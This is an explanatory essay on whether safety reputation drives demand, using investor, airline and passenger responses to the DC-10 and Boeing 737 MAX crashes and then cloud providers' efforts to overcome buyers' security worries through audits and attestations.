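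The shares recovered some of the loss when evidence emerged that improper maintenance had probably caused the crash. Chalk still found a significant net loss of 14% to 22%, measured to various dates in July. When another researcher, Karels, tried to reproduce the result in 1989, his estimates ranged from a 1% gain to a 21% loss, and none was statistically significant. Such disagreement is unsurprising over a period this long. If the daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation of their total over 30 trading days would be about 11%, and even a 21% loss would fall just short of significance.

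Other crashes had much less effect on aircraft makers' shares. Chalk's 1987 study of 19 crashes in which the aircraft was suspect found that makers' shares fell by an average of about 4% over five days, but found no significant effect for Boeing or Lockheed. Chance and Ferris found no effect on makers' shares when they averaged across crashes of all causes. *Market forces and aircraft safety* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis on three crashes, found that the effect varied with the cause.

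The Sioux City crash shows how easily share prices can be misread. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by nearly 7% that day, but the crash happened after the market had closed, and the company had announced unexpectedly large losses that day. The next day its shares fell by 0.9% and the market by 0.7%, a difference far too small to attribute to the crash.

Chalk argued that market forces can make manufacturers invest in safety even when passengers don't understand the technology. Rose was not convinced, because the best evidence came from the DC-10 crash in Chicago, after which investors may have been reacting to the FAA more than to the aircraft's damaged reputation. The FAA could have required expensive changes before McDonnell Douglas delivered another DC-10.

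The airlines' share prices support Rose's concern. Karels found that American's shares fell by 5.3% when the FAA announced the grounding, and those of other airlines with DC-10s by 2.9%, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. *The Relationship Between the Equity Return Levels of Airline Companies* (Mansur, Cochran and Froio, 1989) also found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they owned. The other DC-10 airlines were not involved in the Chicago crash, but they would lose revenue while their DC-10s were grounded. An airline choosing its next aircraft therefore had a financial reason to avoid a type that regulators might ground, even if it expected passengers to return within months.

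## Boeing's customers, passengers and costs after the 737 MAX crashes

Regulators grounded the DC-10 for 37 days, but they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer in China. The MAX is therefore a strong test of whether a dangerous reputation drives airlines and passengers away from an aircraft. Most airlines kept their orders, and there is little sign that many passengers avoided the plane once it returned. Boeing lost billions of dollars and a large part of the market mainly because it could not deliver aircraft.

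### Two crashes and a missing panel

In 2011, Boeing announced the MAX, a version of its single-aisle 737 with larger, more efficient engines, to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, explain that the engines had to sit further forward and higher off the ground, which made the aircraft less stable. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' handbook.

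On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the MAX within a day. The FAA was one of the last regulators to ground it, on March 13. It allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 with new software and pilot training.

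On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found signs that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The missing bolts were a manufacturing error, unlike the design flaw in MCAS. The FAA grounded similar MAX 9s for about three weeks.

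### What passengers told surveys

Surveys in the spring of 2019 suggested that many passengers would avoid the MAX. The consulting firm Atmosphere Research Group surveyed 2,000 American passengers, and only 14% said they would definitely fly on a MAX within six months of its return, according to ThePrint's *Boeing 737 Max set to fly soon, but customers don’t want to*. More than 40% said they would accept a more expensive or less convenient flight to avoid it. The bank Barclays surveyed 1,765 fliers and found that 44% would wait a year or more before flying on a MAX and 52% would rather fly on another type of aircraft, according to Gregg's *Some fliers plan to avoid Boeing 737 Max for a year*.

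The 14% figure makes opposition to the MAX look stronger than it was. Only about 20% said they would definitely avoid the plane in the first six months, so most of the other 86% were somewhere in between. Opinions also softened a little with time. In a repeated 2019 survey described by Zhang, the share of people willing to fly on the MAX rose from 32% to 46% in six months, although 48% remained fairly negative.

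Some of the firms behind these surveys expected fewer passengers to avoid the MAX than said they would. Atmosphere thought that fewer than 40% would avoid it, according to Travel Market Report, but warned that even a tenth of the avoidance in its survey would affect a large number of passengers. Travel Weekly reported that 70% of the 1,000 respondents to a survey by the bank UBS would hesitate to book a MAX flight, but that two-thirds seldom or never checked the aircraft type before booking. UBS estimated that only about 3% would actually avoid the plane. In AVweb's *Flying Public Has Mixed View Of The 737 MAX*, 57% of people said the ticket price mattered most when booking, and 3% said the aircraft model did.

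Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst, told Gregg that the Barclays numbers "mean absolutely nothing", because passengers would usually have to pay more, change planes or fly at a bad time to avoid the MAX.

### What passengers did

Fortune (2019) reported that some anxious passengers tried to avoid the MAX right after the second crash, before the FAA grounded it, but ran into high fees for changing flights. One faced a charge of $1,636 to change a single leg, nearly three times what she had paid for her ticket. Her case shows that avoiding the plane could be expensive, but it doesn't show how many passengers shared her fear.

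Zhang examined whether passengers were avoiding the MAX by looking at advance bookings for flights that airlines had scheduled with it for later in 2020. The best evidence comes from American's route between Miami and New York's LaGuardia airport, where the airline planned to switch five of its 12 daily flights to the MAX on August 18. On March 1, before the pandemic reduced demand, Zhang counted the occupied seats on the airline's online seat maps for the two weeks on either side of that date. The five flights averaged 29.6 occupied seats for dates before the switch and 29.0 for dates after it. Their share of the route's bookings fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. Neither change was statistically significant.

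One of Zhang's regressions, which adjusted for fares, departure times and days of the week, did give weak evidence that passengers avoided the MAX. MAX flights had 1.7 fewer occupied seats than expected, or about 6% of the average. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it could be noise, but it would also be consistent with a small minority of passengers checking the aircraft type. The data are too limited to distinguish between these explanations, because many passengers book less than five months before departure and those with the cheapest tickets could not choose a seat.

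There seems to be no good published study of bookings or fares after the MAX returned, partly because of the pandemic. American resumed MAX flights in December 2020, when traffic was far below normal, so comparing passenger numbers before and after the grounding would be almost useless for judging how passengers responded to the aircraft. A useful study would have to compare MAX flights with other flights on the same routes at similar times. It would need fares as well as bookings because, as Arnold Barnett pointed out in his INFORMS article, airlines' pricing software would automatically cut fares on any flights that people avoided, so the planes could stay as full as ever.

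The available reporting suggests that few passengers avoided the MAX after it returned to service. Most airlines with the MAX let passengers switch to another aircraft, so fees were less of an obstacle than in 2019. About half a year after the return, Russell and Unnikrishnan (2021) concluded in *The 737 Max Is Back* that most passengers did not know they were on a MAX, and that those who knew did not seem to care. They relied on reporting, not a statistical comparison, but the airlines they covered would have noticed if a large share of customers had asked to switch.

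The door-plug blowout revived the fear for a while. The travel website Kayak lets users exclude MAX flights from their search results, and use of this filter rose to 15 times its usual level in the following days (McCarthy, 2024, *Why a Boeing 737 Max filter on Kayak spiked in usage*). It's hard to tell whether that matters without knowing the usual level. If one search in 1,000 normally used the filter, the increase would bring it to 1.5% of searches. People appear to have blamed Boeing more than the airlines. Net trust in Boeing among American adults fell by 16 points between December 2023 and February 2024, but trust in airlines held up (Morning Consult, 2024, *Trust in Boeing Continues to Dip, but It’s Not Impacting Airlines*).

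### Orders and deliveries since 2018

How airlines and leasing companies responded is much better documented than how passengers did. Net orders in this table are new orders minus cancellations and orders switched to other models. The figures through 2025 are the manufacturers' own totals.

| Year | Boeing net orders | Airbus net orders | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two companies' deliveries |
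|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 893 | 747 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 54 | 768 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | −471 | 268 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2021 | 479 | 507 | 340 | 611 | 36% |
| 2022 | 774 | 820 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2023 | 1,314 | 2,094 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 377 | 826 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 1,173 | 889 | 600 | 793 | 43% |
| January to October 2026 | – | – | 524 | About 620 | About 46% |

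The worst year for orders was 2020, when customers canceled 655 Boeing aircraft, most of them MAXs, and only 115 Airbus aircraft. Airlines could usually cancel without a penalty once a delivery was more than a year late, and the grounding had made hundreds of MAXs late just as the pandemic hit and airlines stopped needing new planes. Airbus's customers wanted to cancel too, but fewer of them had the right to, so the difference in cancellations doesn't show that airlines distrusted the MAX.

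Boeing's order backlog fell from nearly 5,900 aircraft at the end of 2018 to just over 4,000 two years later, partly because the company stopped counting orders that it doubted customers would complete. Airlines later returned, and Boeing (2026) reported a backlog of more than 6,100 aircraft at the end of 2025, larger than before the crashes. After the door-plug blowout, Bank of America analysts warned that the public might lose confidence in the MAX, which could eventually hurt sales, according to Fortune (2024). Orders were weak in 2024, but in 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018.

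Demand has stayed strong in 2026. Boeing booked 300 orders in the third quarter (CAPA, *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*). It booked 165 more in October, its best October since 1997, and nobody canceled an order that month. The leasing company Avolon ordered 140 of the 165, all MAXs (airliners.de, *Boeing liefert im Oktober weniger Flugzeuge aus*, 2026). Airbus took 1,174 orders in the first nine months of the year, before cancellations (CAPA, *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026*).

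Boeing's deliveries have recovered more slowly. Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026) puts them at 524 for the year so far, up 6% from 493 at the same point in 2025. Airbus needed to deliver about 250 aircraft in the last two months of the year to reach its target of 870, according to dpa-AFX's *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern* (2026). The two companies' deliveries were almost level in 2018, but from 2019 through 2025 Airbus delivered 4,995 aircraft and Boeing 2,833.

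### Why most airlines stayed

An airline that wanted to leave Boeing could not switch to Airbus quickly. At the end of 2018, Airbus had a backlog of about 7,600 aircraft, which was more than nine years of work at that year's rate of 800 deliveries. A new customer could buy from a leasing company or from another airline that no longer wanted its place in the queue, but a large airline could not replace its whole fleet that way.

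Retraining crews for a new aircraft type cost the most for airlines that had saved money by flying only one. Southwest flew only 737s and operated two-thirds of all MAX flights in the US, according to Divakaruni and Navarro. American and United had other types they could use instead, and could use their spare aircraft more.

Southwest also passed some of the cost of the grounding on to its passengers. With fewer planes, it raised fares on routes that had used the MAX by an average of 1.7%, or about $4. Fares at American and United rose roughly in line with the extra cost of flying less efficient aircraft. These increases reduced the airlines' losses from the grounding, but they came from a shortage of seats, so they don't show how passengers felt about the MAX.

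Discounts probably also helped to keep customers, though airlines and manufacturers keep their agreed prices secret. Boeing could compensate an airline for the grounding with concessions on future aircraft instead of cash, which were worthless if the airline stopped buying from Boeing. Some buyers saw an opportunity. In June 2019, with the MAX grounded, British Airways' parent company, IAG, announced that it intended to buy 200, but its firm order in 2022 was for 50, with options for 100 more. Ryanair ordered another 75 in December 2020.

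These airlines may have had good reason to trust the repaired aircraft, because several regulators had examined it more closely than almost any other. Their orders are therefore evidence that airlines forgive a fault once they believe the maker has fixed it, but not evidence that they don't care about safety.

### Where Boeing lost ground

Boeing lost some loyal customers. Qantas, KLM and the British airline Jet2 had relied on the 737 for short routes, and all three chose Airbus aircraft in 2021 to replace or expand those fleets. They had commercial reasons, including the popularity of the larger A321neo, and did not say they thought the MAX was unsafe. Airbus was also ahead before the crashes. By early 2019 Airbus had sold about 6,500 A320neo-family aircraft and Boeing had sold about 5,000 MAXs, which gave Airbus 57% of the combined total.

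Boeing lost other business because of delays. Regulators became much more cautious about approving new versions of the MAX, and by the end of 2025 the FAA had still not certified the largest, the MAX 10, years after Boeing had planned to deliver it. United got tired of waiting and arranged in 2024 to lease 35 Airbus A321neos. Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023, which helped Airbus in China, as did trade disputes between China and the United States.

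Boeing could be late delivering even the orders it kept. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) reports that the 2024 incidents led Ryanair to postpone 30% of its deliveries and cut its planned flights. Such delays give an airline a reason to buy from Airbus next time, even if it considers the MAX safe.

Some of the gap in deliveries has causes other than the MAX. Manufacturing defects stopped Boeing from delivering most of its 787s for long periods in 2021 and 2022, and a strike closed its main factories for more than seven weeks in 2024. In October 2026 Boeing's chief executive expected the company to miss its target of about 500 deliveries of the 737 for the year, and the supply of wings was limiting production.

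### What the MAX cost Boeing

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion. Later settlements raise the total to almost $21 billion:

| Type of cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines and other customers | $8.3 billion |
| Higher cost of building 737s, as production slowed | $6.3 billion |
| Stopping and restarting production in 2020 | About $4 billion |
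| Payments to a fund for victims' families under the 2021 and 2025 agreements with the Justice Department | $0.9 billion |
| Criminal fines and a settlement with the securities regulator | $0.7 billion |
| Safety and compliance spending required by the 2025 agreement | $0.5 billion |

This total leaves out Boeing's private settlements with families, which are mostly confidential, and the $443 million it set aside to compensate airlines for the MAX 9 grounding in 2024. It also leaves out lost sales. Divakaruni and Navarro cite a 2020 estimate that 1,200 canceled orders could cost Boeing up to $60 billion. That figure is an upper limit on lost revenue, not lost profit, and Boeing has since sold many of those places in its production schedule to other airlines. RepRisk's *The Boeing Company* (2026), a case study by a firm that sells data on business risks, adds that the crisis put sustained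 pressure on Boeing's credit rating.

Fines made up only about 3% of Boeing's total costs. Nearly 90% came from compensating customers for aircraft they couldn't use or hadn't received, and from slowing and halting production. These costs grew with every month of the grounding, so Boeing would have avoided most of them if regulators had cleared the MAX as quickly as the FAA cleared the DC-10.

After the door-plug blowout, the FAA also limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. The limit probably cost Boeing less than it might seem. The company had been building 52 737s a month before the crashes, but for most of 2024 the strike and its own efforts to fix quality problems kept it below 38. It reached 38 in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and the FAA raised the limit to 42 that October. If Boeing could have built 42 a month during those five months, the limit delayed about 20 aircraft,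 or $1 billion in sales at an assumed $50 million each. Boeing now plans to reach 47 a month in early 2027, still below its 2018 rate.

### How investors reacted to the 2024 incidents

Cró and colleagues did an event study of eight nonfatal events in the first half of 2024, beginning with the door-plug blowout. Over three days, the average abnormal return was −3.69% for Boeing's shares, 2.11% for Airbus's and 2.50% for those of the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer. Over seven days, Boeing's average was −6.30%. After the door-plug blowout, Boeing's abnormal return was −5.95% over three days and −10.95% over seven.

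The gains at Airbus and Embraer suggest that investors expected airlines to switch to Boeing's rivals, rather than expecting the damage to spread to those rivals. That makes sense for aircraft, because an airline that loses faith in Boeing still needs planes. Airlines' shares did not react significantly on average, but shares in airlines with many Boeing aircraft lost 1.47%, while shares in airlines with few or none gained 1.15%. The difference is statistically significant, but the exact figures are doubtful because the two groups' averages don't combine to give the paper's overall average.

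The eight events are also weaker evidence than eight separate crashes would be. Three fell on consecutive trading days, March 7, 8 and 11, so a window of one day on each side includes March 8 for all three. Cró and colleagues used statistical tests that allow for overlapping events, but overlapping events still provide less information than separate ones. Two other events happened on a weekend, and one of them, a Southwest flight that rolled from side to side on May 25, did not become widely known until June.

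The largest three-day loss, 8.34%, came around March 11, when a LATAM 787 suddenly dropped in flight. But reports of a criminal investigation into the door plug had appeared the weekend before, and on March 11 the press reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of its production. The shares also lost 2.30% around March 7, when a wheel fell off a United 777, though the plane was about 20 years old and so the incident was very weak evidence of how Boeing builds aircraft today. Investors were probably reacting more to the accumulating trouble at Boeing, including the chance of tougher regulation, than to each incident.

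### Unsafe design or the regulators' response

The months between the two MAX crashes offer a rough test of whether investors punished the design itself. The aircraft was still in service and selling, and its flaws did no lasting harm to Boeing's market value. Boeing's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 the public learned about MCAS and pilots complained that Boeing had not told them about it, but regulators let the MAX keep flying. By March 1, 2019, the shares had reached a record, more than 20% above their price before the crash.

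One explanation is that investors had not yet understood the flaw. Many people blamed Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft would have reassured investors, so their calm doesn't prove that they would have ignored a design fault they knew about.

The second crash changed investors' minds, but by then regulators were acting too. Boeing's shares fell by 5.3% on March 11, the first trading day after the crash, and by 6.1% on March 12, while the wider market rose on both days. China had grounded the MAX before trading opened on the first day, and Britain and the European Union grounded it on the second. When the FAA finally did the same on March 13, Boeing's shares barely moved, presumably because investors already expected it. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall was due to the news that the MAX was dangerous and how much to the news that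 airlines would have to stop flying it.

A cleaner case came on the evening of January 24, 2024, when the FAA announced that the grounded MAX 9s could fly again after inspection, but that Boeing could not increase production. Boeing's shares fell by almost 6% the next day, even though the end of the grounding was good news for the company and nothing new had emerged about the aircraft's safety.

Research on other accidents offers some evidence that investors care about fault. Cró and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Krieger and Chen in which aircraft makers' shares kept falling for weeks after crashes that might have been the maker's fault, and recovered when there was no such link. But a maker at fault also faces lawsuits, inspections and compulsory repairs, so we would expect this pattern whether investors feared angry customers or regulators. Rose found the same difficulty with the DC-10.

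Boeing's accounts and order book suggest that regulators did more than customers to make the crashes costly. Almost all of the measurable cost came from the grounding and slower production, while most airlines kept buying the aircraft and most passengers apparently kept flying on it. American and Southwest were still flying the MAX and defending it in the days before the FAA grounded it in March 2019. Without the groundings, Boeing would probably have paid only for a software update and some large lawsuits, at least until a third crash.

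## How cloud providers turned security from an objection into a reason to buy

Airlines kept buying the 737 MAX partly because regulators had checked Boeing's repairs. The companies selling cloud computing in 2008 had no comparable regulator to vouch for them, and many potential business customers doubted that their services were secure. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cloud computing in its glossary entry *cloud computing* as using a shared pool of computing resources over a network, on demand. A company that moves to the cloud therefore keeps its data on machines it doesn't own, often alongside other companies' data.

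Most large businesses have since moved at least some of their computing to the cloud. There is good evidence that providers had to deal with security worries to reach cautious customers, but much less evidence that better security won them business from rival providers.

### What buyers said they were afraid of

In 2008 the market research firm IDC asked 244 IT executives and their colleagues in other departments to rate nine possible problems with cloud services. IDC's *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2* (2008) found that security was "by far" the biggest concern. Vander Veen, in *Cloud Computing Survey Shows Growing Acceptance*, reports that three-quarters of respondents ranked it first. But IDC had people rate each problem separately, so the same person could call all nine serious.

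When IDC repeated the survey in 2009, security came first again. The midpoint of the scores for the various problems was 81% (Gens, 2009, *New IDC IT Cloud Services Survey*), so security's high score partly reflects a question that made it easy for respondents to express worry about everything.

Other surveys asked narrower questions and got lower figures. *Cloud computing*, from the IT managers' magazine CIO, let people choose up to three concerns. Forrester's *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption* asked for the top reason for not using the cloud. A few years later Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asked companies that already used the cloud what kept them from using it more, as reported in Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014).

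| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share naming security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO, August 2008 | 173 IT and business leaders | Up to three greatest concerns | 45% |
| IDC, 2008 | 244 IT executives and colleagues | Rating of each of nine problems | About 75% |
| Forrester, 2009 | More than 2,200 IT decision makers | Top reason for not using the cloud | 49% of large companies, 51% of smaller ones |
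| Eurostat, early 2014 | EU companies already using the cloud | Factors limiting further use | 39% |

Forrester's question comes closest to measuring lost sales. Only 3% of large companies were then renting pay-per-use virtual servers, so nearly all of them were explaining why they had not bought the service.

These answers are still stated preferences, and some respondents had a reason to dislike the cloud. IDC's respondents listed a smaller IT staff among the cloud's main benefits. In CIO's survey, 38% of heads of IT said the cloud was not in their plans, compared with 29% of all respondents. An IT manager worried about the department's budget might have cited security because it sounded like a more respectable objection.

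Many of the companies running such surveys also sold cloud services or advice about them. *A survey study on major technical barriers affecting the decision to adopt* (2017) lists surveys by the telecommunications companies NTT and TELUS and the consulting firms KPMG and PwC. *Security Risks, Cost Hamper Adoption of Cloud Computing, Survey Finds* (Eddy, 2010) describes a survey that Mimecast paid for. Mimecast sold cloud-based security and could benefit if companies worried about security.

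But similar worries appeared in official statistics. In the Eurostat survey, 57% of large companies and 38% of smaller ones named the risk of a security breach as an obstacle to using cloud services (Saran, *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe*, 2014). In Finland, where half of companies already paid for cloud services, the main obstacle was instead a lack of information and expertise (Statistics Finland, *One-half of enterprises use cloud services*, 2014).

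### How providers made themselves easier to trust

Gens called security the "top opportunity" for suppliers and predicted that those who dealt with it best would gain market share. Suppliers had no obvious way to do this. *Effectively and Securely Using the Cloud Computing Paradigm* (Mell and Grance, 2009), a presentation from the US standards agency, listed several security advantages of the cloud, including dedicated security teams and greater investment. But customers lost physical control of their data, couldn't examine a provider's proprietary systems and had to trust its account of how it protected them.

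Providers responded partly by paying outsiders to inspect them. The three best-known attestations are SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for SOC 2. The provider describes its system and lists its controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to protect data. The controls must meet the institute's criteria for security, and the provider can add others, such as availability and privacy. The provider hires an independent accounting firm to examine the controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

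Suppose one control is that employees who leave the provider lose access to its systems within a day. The auditor might pick 25 people who left during the year and check when the provider closed their accounts. If two of them kept access for a week, the report would list this as an exception.

A prospective customer usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the report. It contains the auditor's opinion, a description of the system and, in a Type 2 report, each test and its result. It also lists the controls customers must operate themselves.

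A SOC 2 report contains far more detail than a crash-test rating but is harder to use for comparing products. It gives no score, and two providers with clean reports may have chosen different controls. The auditor mostly checks whether the provider followed its own procedures, which is weaker evidence than a crash test. The provider also pays the auditor, though an accounting firm that approved bad controls would risk its license and reputation.

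ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security. A certification body audits the organization and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. The buyer sees the certificate and what it covers, but usually not the results of individual tests.

FedRAMP, which the US government set up in 2011, assesses cloud services against a federal list of security controls. Its main commercial benefit is that one agency can reuse another's review. As a hypothetical example, if 50 agencies each spent $200,000 checking the same provider, the total would be $10 million. If one agency spent $1 million on a full review and the other 49 each spent $20,000 reading it, the total would be about $2 million. A SOC 2 report saves private customers money in the same way.

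European governments had similar worries. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that most countries saw the benefits of the cloud but were reluctant to move their services to it, and proposed a 14-step security framework to encourage them, according to Out-Law.

### Dividing the work between provider and customer

An audit of the provider can't protect a customer who chooses a weak password, so providers published a division of duties, usually called shared responsibility. In Amazon Web Services' summary, Amazon is responsible for "security of the cloud" and the customer for "security in the cloud".

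The boundary between the provider's responsibilities and the customer's depends on what the customer rents. GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a decision on a disputed government contract, describes two common arrangements. With infrastructure as a service, the provider looks after the network, storage, servers and the software that divides each server among users. The customer looks after everything that runs on top, including the operating system, applications and data. With platform as a service, the provider also takes over the operating system, leaving the customer only its applications and data to look after.

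This division makes clear what customers still have to do, but it also limits what a provider has to answer for. If a customer accidentally makes a database public, the provider can say that its own part of the system worked. A provider can therefore have a clean audit report while its customers keep losing data.

Providers also sold or gave customers tools for their share of the security work. Since 2013, Amazon has offered a log of actions in a customer's account, which helps the customer investigate a suspected break-in. Since 2014, it has also offered a service for managing the keys needed to read encrypted data. One person in CIO's survey had complained that the cloud "places too many variables out of our control", and these tools gave customers back some of that control.

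Cloud providers still needed customers and case studies to point to. CIO's respondents considered the lack of them a real obstacle in 2008, and a cautious bank wanted to see other cautious organizations move to the cloud first.

### What the CIA paid Amazon for

The most famous reference customer was the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). In June 2012 it invited bids for a contract, worth up to $600 million before any extensions, to build a cloud that US intelligence agencies would share. The winner would install and run a copy of its public cloud on government premises. The CIA chose Amazon over IBM in February 2013, three months before Amazon received its first FedRAMP authorization.

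IBM challenged the decision, so the CIA's ratings became public. Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, the court ruling that settled the case, gives them in full:

| What the CIA assessed | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the technology | Very good | Marginal |
| Written description of the technology | Exceptional | Very good |
| Promised quality of service | Very good | Satisfactory |
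| Plans for managing the project | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence based on past performance | High | Moderate |
| Security | Pass | Pass |
| Price as evaluated by the CIA | $148.1 million | $93.9 million |
| Overall risk of the proposal | Low | High |

Even the CIA graded security only as pass or fail, so a bidder that far exceeded its requirements would have received the same grade as one that barely met them. Amazon and IBM both passed, so neither gained an advantage under that heading.

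The CIA was willing to pay 58% more for Amazon's bid because it considered the technology better. IBM seemed to say in its final proposal that its existing cloud couldn't automatically add capacity for customers' own applications. The CIA also saw an advantage in convenience, expecting Amazon's approach to make the cloud easier to start using and therefore more widely adopted.

The CIA relaxed one security term for Amazon. Its standard contract required the supplier to certify that it would try to ensure that all software it provided was free of viruses. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit this to software Amazon had developed itself. GAO thought this was unfair to IBM, which had not been offered the same change. It also faulted the CIA's price comparison and recommended reopening the competition. Judge Wheeler disagreed, ruling that the clause was redundant and that IBM had never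 had a chance of winning.

The contract may still have been worth more to Amazon as a reference than as revenue. A commentator quoted by WRAL TechWire said it "undercuts the argument that the cloud isn't secure" and might open up the rest of the government market. That is plausible, because few buyers could claim to need more secrecy than the CIA. But the CIA got a private copy of Amazon's cloud in its own building, while a bank that signed up for the ordinary service would share machines with other customers. Nobody seems to have measured how many customers the contract brought in.

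### Buyers who say they moved for security

Some companies say they moved to the cloud because it was more secure. The best evidence comes from a survey by the Japanese government, which had no cloud service to sell. *平成26年版 情報通信白書* (2014), an annual white paper from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that at the end of 2013, 15.1% of 720 companies using the cloud cited better protection against leaks and similar problems as a reason. It was the ninth most common reason, and the top two were not having to keep equipment and maintenance staff in-house (38.8%) and the low initial cost (36.9%).

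Safety in a broader sense has become more important since then. In 2024 more than 40% of companies using the cloud said it was useful as a backup in a disaster, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Communication Usage Trend Survey of 2024* (2025). This safety benefit matters especially in a country with frequent earthquakes, but it protects against data loss, not theft. In the ministry's survey for 2025, the most common reason companies gave for using the cloud was that employees could use it from any place or device (50.7%).

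Security specialists are divided over whether the cloud is safer. *Industry Perception of Security Challenges with Identity Access Management Solutions* (2024) surveyed them about systems that control who can log in to what. Of those surveyed, 53.4% considered cloud versions more secure, while 41% preferred the security of systems on a company's own premises. These opinions don't show that anyone switched to the cloud for its security, but they do suggest that it was no longer obviously the riskier choice.

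Companies that sell security have published comparisons more flattering to the cloud. *Improved 3-Dimensional Security in Cloud Computing* (2014) cites a report by Alert Logic, a security company, in which cloud providers' customers had fewer incidents of every type than companies running their own systems. Alert Logic sold its services to cloud users, so it had an interest in the result. Customers may also have moved their simplest systems to the cloud first and kept the old, complicated and vulnerable ones in-house.

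### Whether better security beats a rival

Security can qualify a provider to bid without helping it win. If a hospital considers only providers with a SOC 2 report, every bidder has one, so the hospital will choose on something else, such as price.

The largest providers now hold most of the same attestations. This resembles what happened when nearly every car earned four or five stars, except that cloud buyers can read the detailed results. A large bank with its own security team may notice that one provider had fewer exceptions or offers better control over encryption keys. Such differences probably decide some contracts. But there seems to be no public record of a buyer explaining that it chose the winner of a large contract mainly for that reason, and the CIA's ratings are a clear example of the opposite.

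Attestations may also protect established providers from new competitors. An audit that costs a large company a small part of its revenue can be a serious expense for a start-up, even one whose service is just as secure. Some of what a provider earns from an attestation may therefore come from having fewer competitors rather than better security.

### Security as a product

Cloud providers also sell security separately, which makes the revenue from it easier to see. Microsoft said in January 2023 that its security business had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous 12 months. That figure covers much more than the cloud, since Microsoft also sells protection for laptops and office networks.

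Google expanded its security business by buying Wiz, its largest acquisition ever. Wiz is a New York company whose software checks customers' cloud systems for weaknesses such as a database left open to the internet. It had turned down an earlier offer from Google that was $9 billion lower, according to Fortune's *Wiz founders’ bold bet* (2025). Google (2025) announced the $32 billion cash deal on March 18, 2025. The deal closed on March 11, 2026, after competition authorities in several countries had reviewed it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

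Wiz reportedly passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2025 (Çıtak, 2026, *Google completes its largest-ever acquisition with $32 billion Wiz deal*), so Google paid about 32 times Wiz's annual revenue. To earn 10% a year on its $32 billion, Google would need $3.2 billion in annual profit, about three times that revenue. Google must have expected Wiz to grow very quickly, to help sell Google's other cloud services, or both.

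Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz shows that companies will pay for cloud security, but not that they choose a cloud provider for it. Wiz works with several providers' clouds, and Google promised to keep supporting customers of Amazon and Microsoft, according to CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition*. Google can therefore now earn money by selling security to a company that chose Amazon's cloud over Google's.

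Selling security separately also gives providers a mixed incentive. Wiz makes money by helping customers with their side of the shared responsibility. Customers would have less reason to buy a product like Wiz if a provider made its cloud so simple and safe that they rarely made mistakes. Volvo, by contrast, built safety into its cars and hoped to sell more cars as a result. A provider may still prefer safe default settings, because customers' mistakes can damage its reputation as well as theirs.

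### Did cost and convenience do most of the work?

A simpler explanation for the cloud's success is that it was cheap and convenient, and security just stopped being an obstacle. The early surveys support this. IDC's respondents in 2008 named speed of deployment as the top benefit, followed by several kinds of cost saving. The same month it reported their fears about security, IDC (2008) forecast that spending on cloud services would nearly triple to $42 billion by 2012. The Open Group (2012), an industry standards body, reported that companies that measured their return on cloud services mostly looked at cost, results and speed.

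Mell and Grance made the same distinction in 2009. They listed cost savings, lower power use and faster software deployment as reasons to move, and wrote that security issues might determine how organizations adopted the cloud. The Eurostat results fit that description, because the companies worried about breaches had already put some of their work in the cloud and were holding back the rest.

Surveys that ask customers why they moved to the cloud can still understate the value of security. Suppose 80 companies would save money by moving, but half refuse because they don't trust the cloud's security. If audits then reassure 30 of those 40, the number of customers rises from 40 to 70, or by 75%. All 70 may truthfully say in a survey that they moved to save money, although 30 of them would not have moved without the audits.

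The Japanese figures suggest that something like this happened. At the end of 2013, 34.4% of companies did not use the cloud and had no plans to. Of the non-users who gave reasons, 37.4% were worried about leaks and other security problems. The number who answered suggests that the ministry put this question only to companies with no plans to use the cloud, in which case about 13% of all companies were staying away at least partly because of security:

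34.4% × 37.4% ≈ 12.9%

By August 2025, 83.5% of companies used the cloud, up from 33.1%, and only 6.8% neither used it nor planned to. Even if security worries kept all of that 6.8% away, the share of companies staying away for that reason had fallen by almost half.

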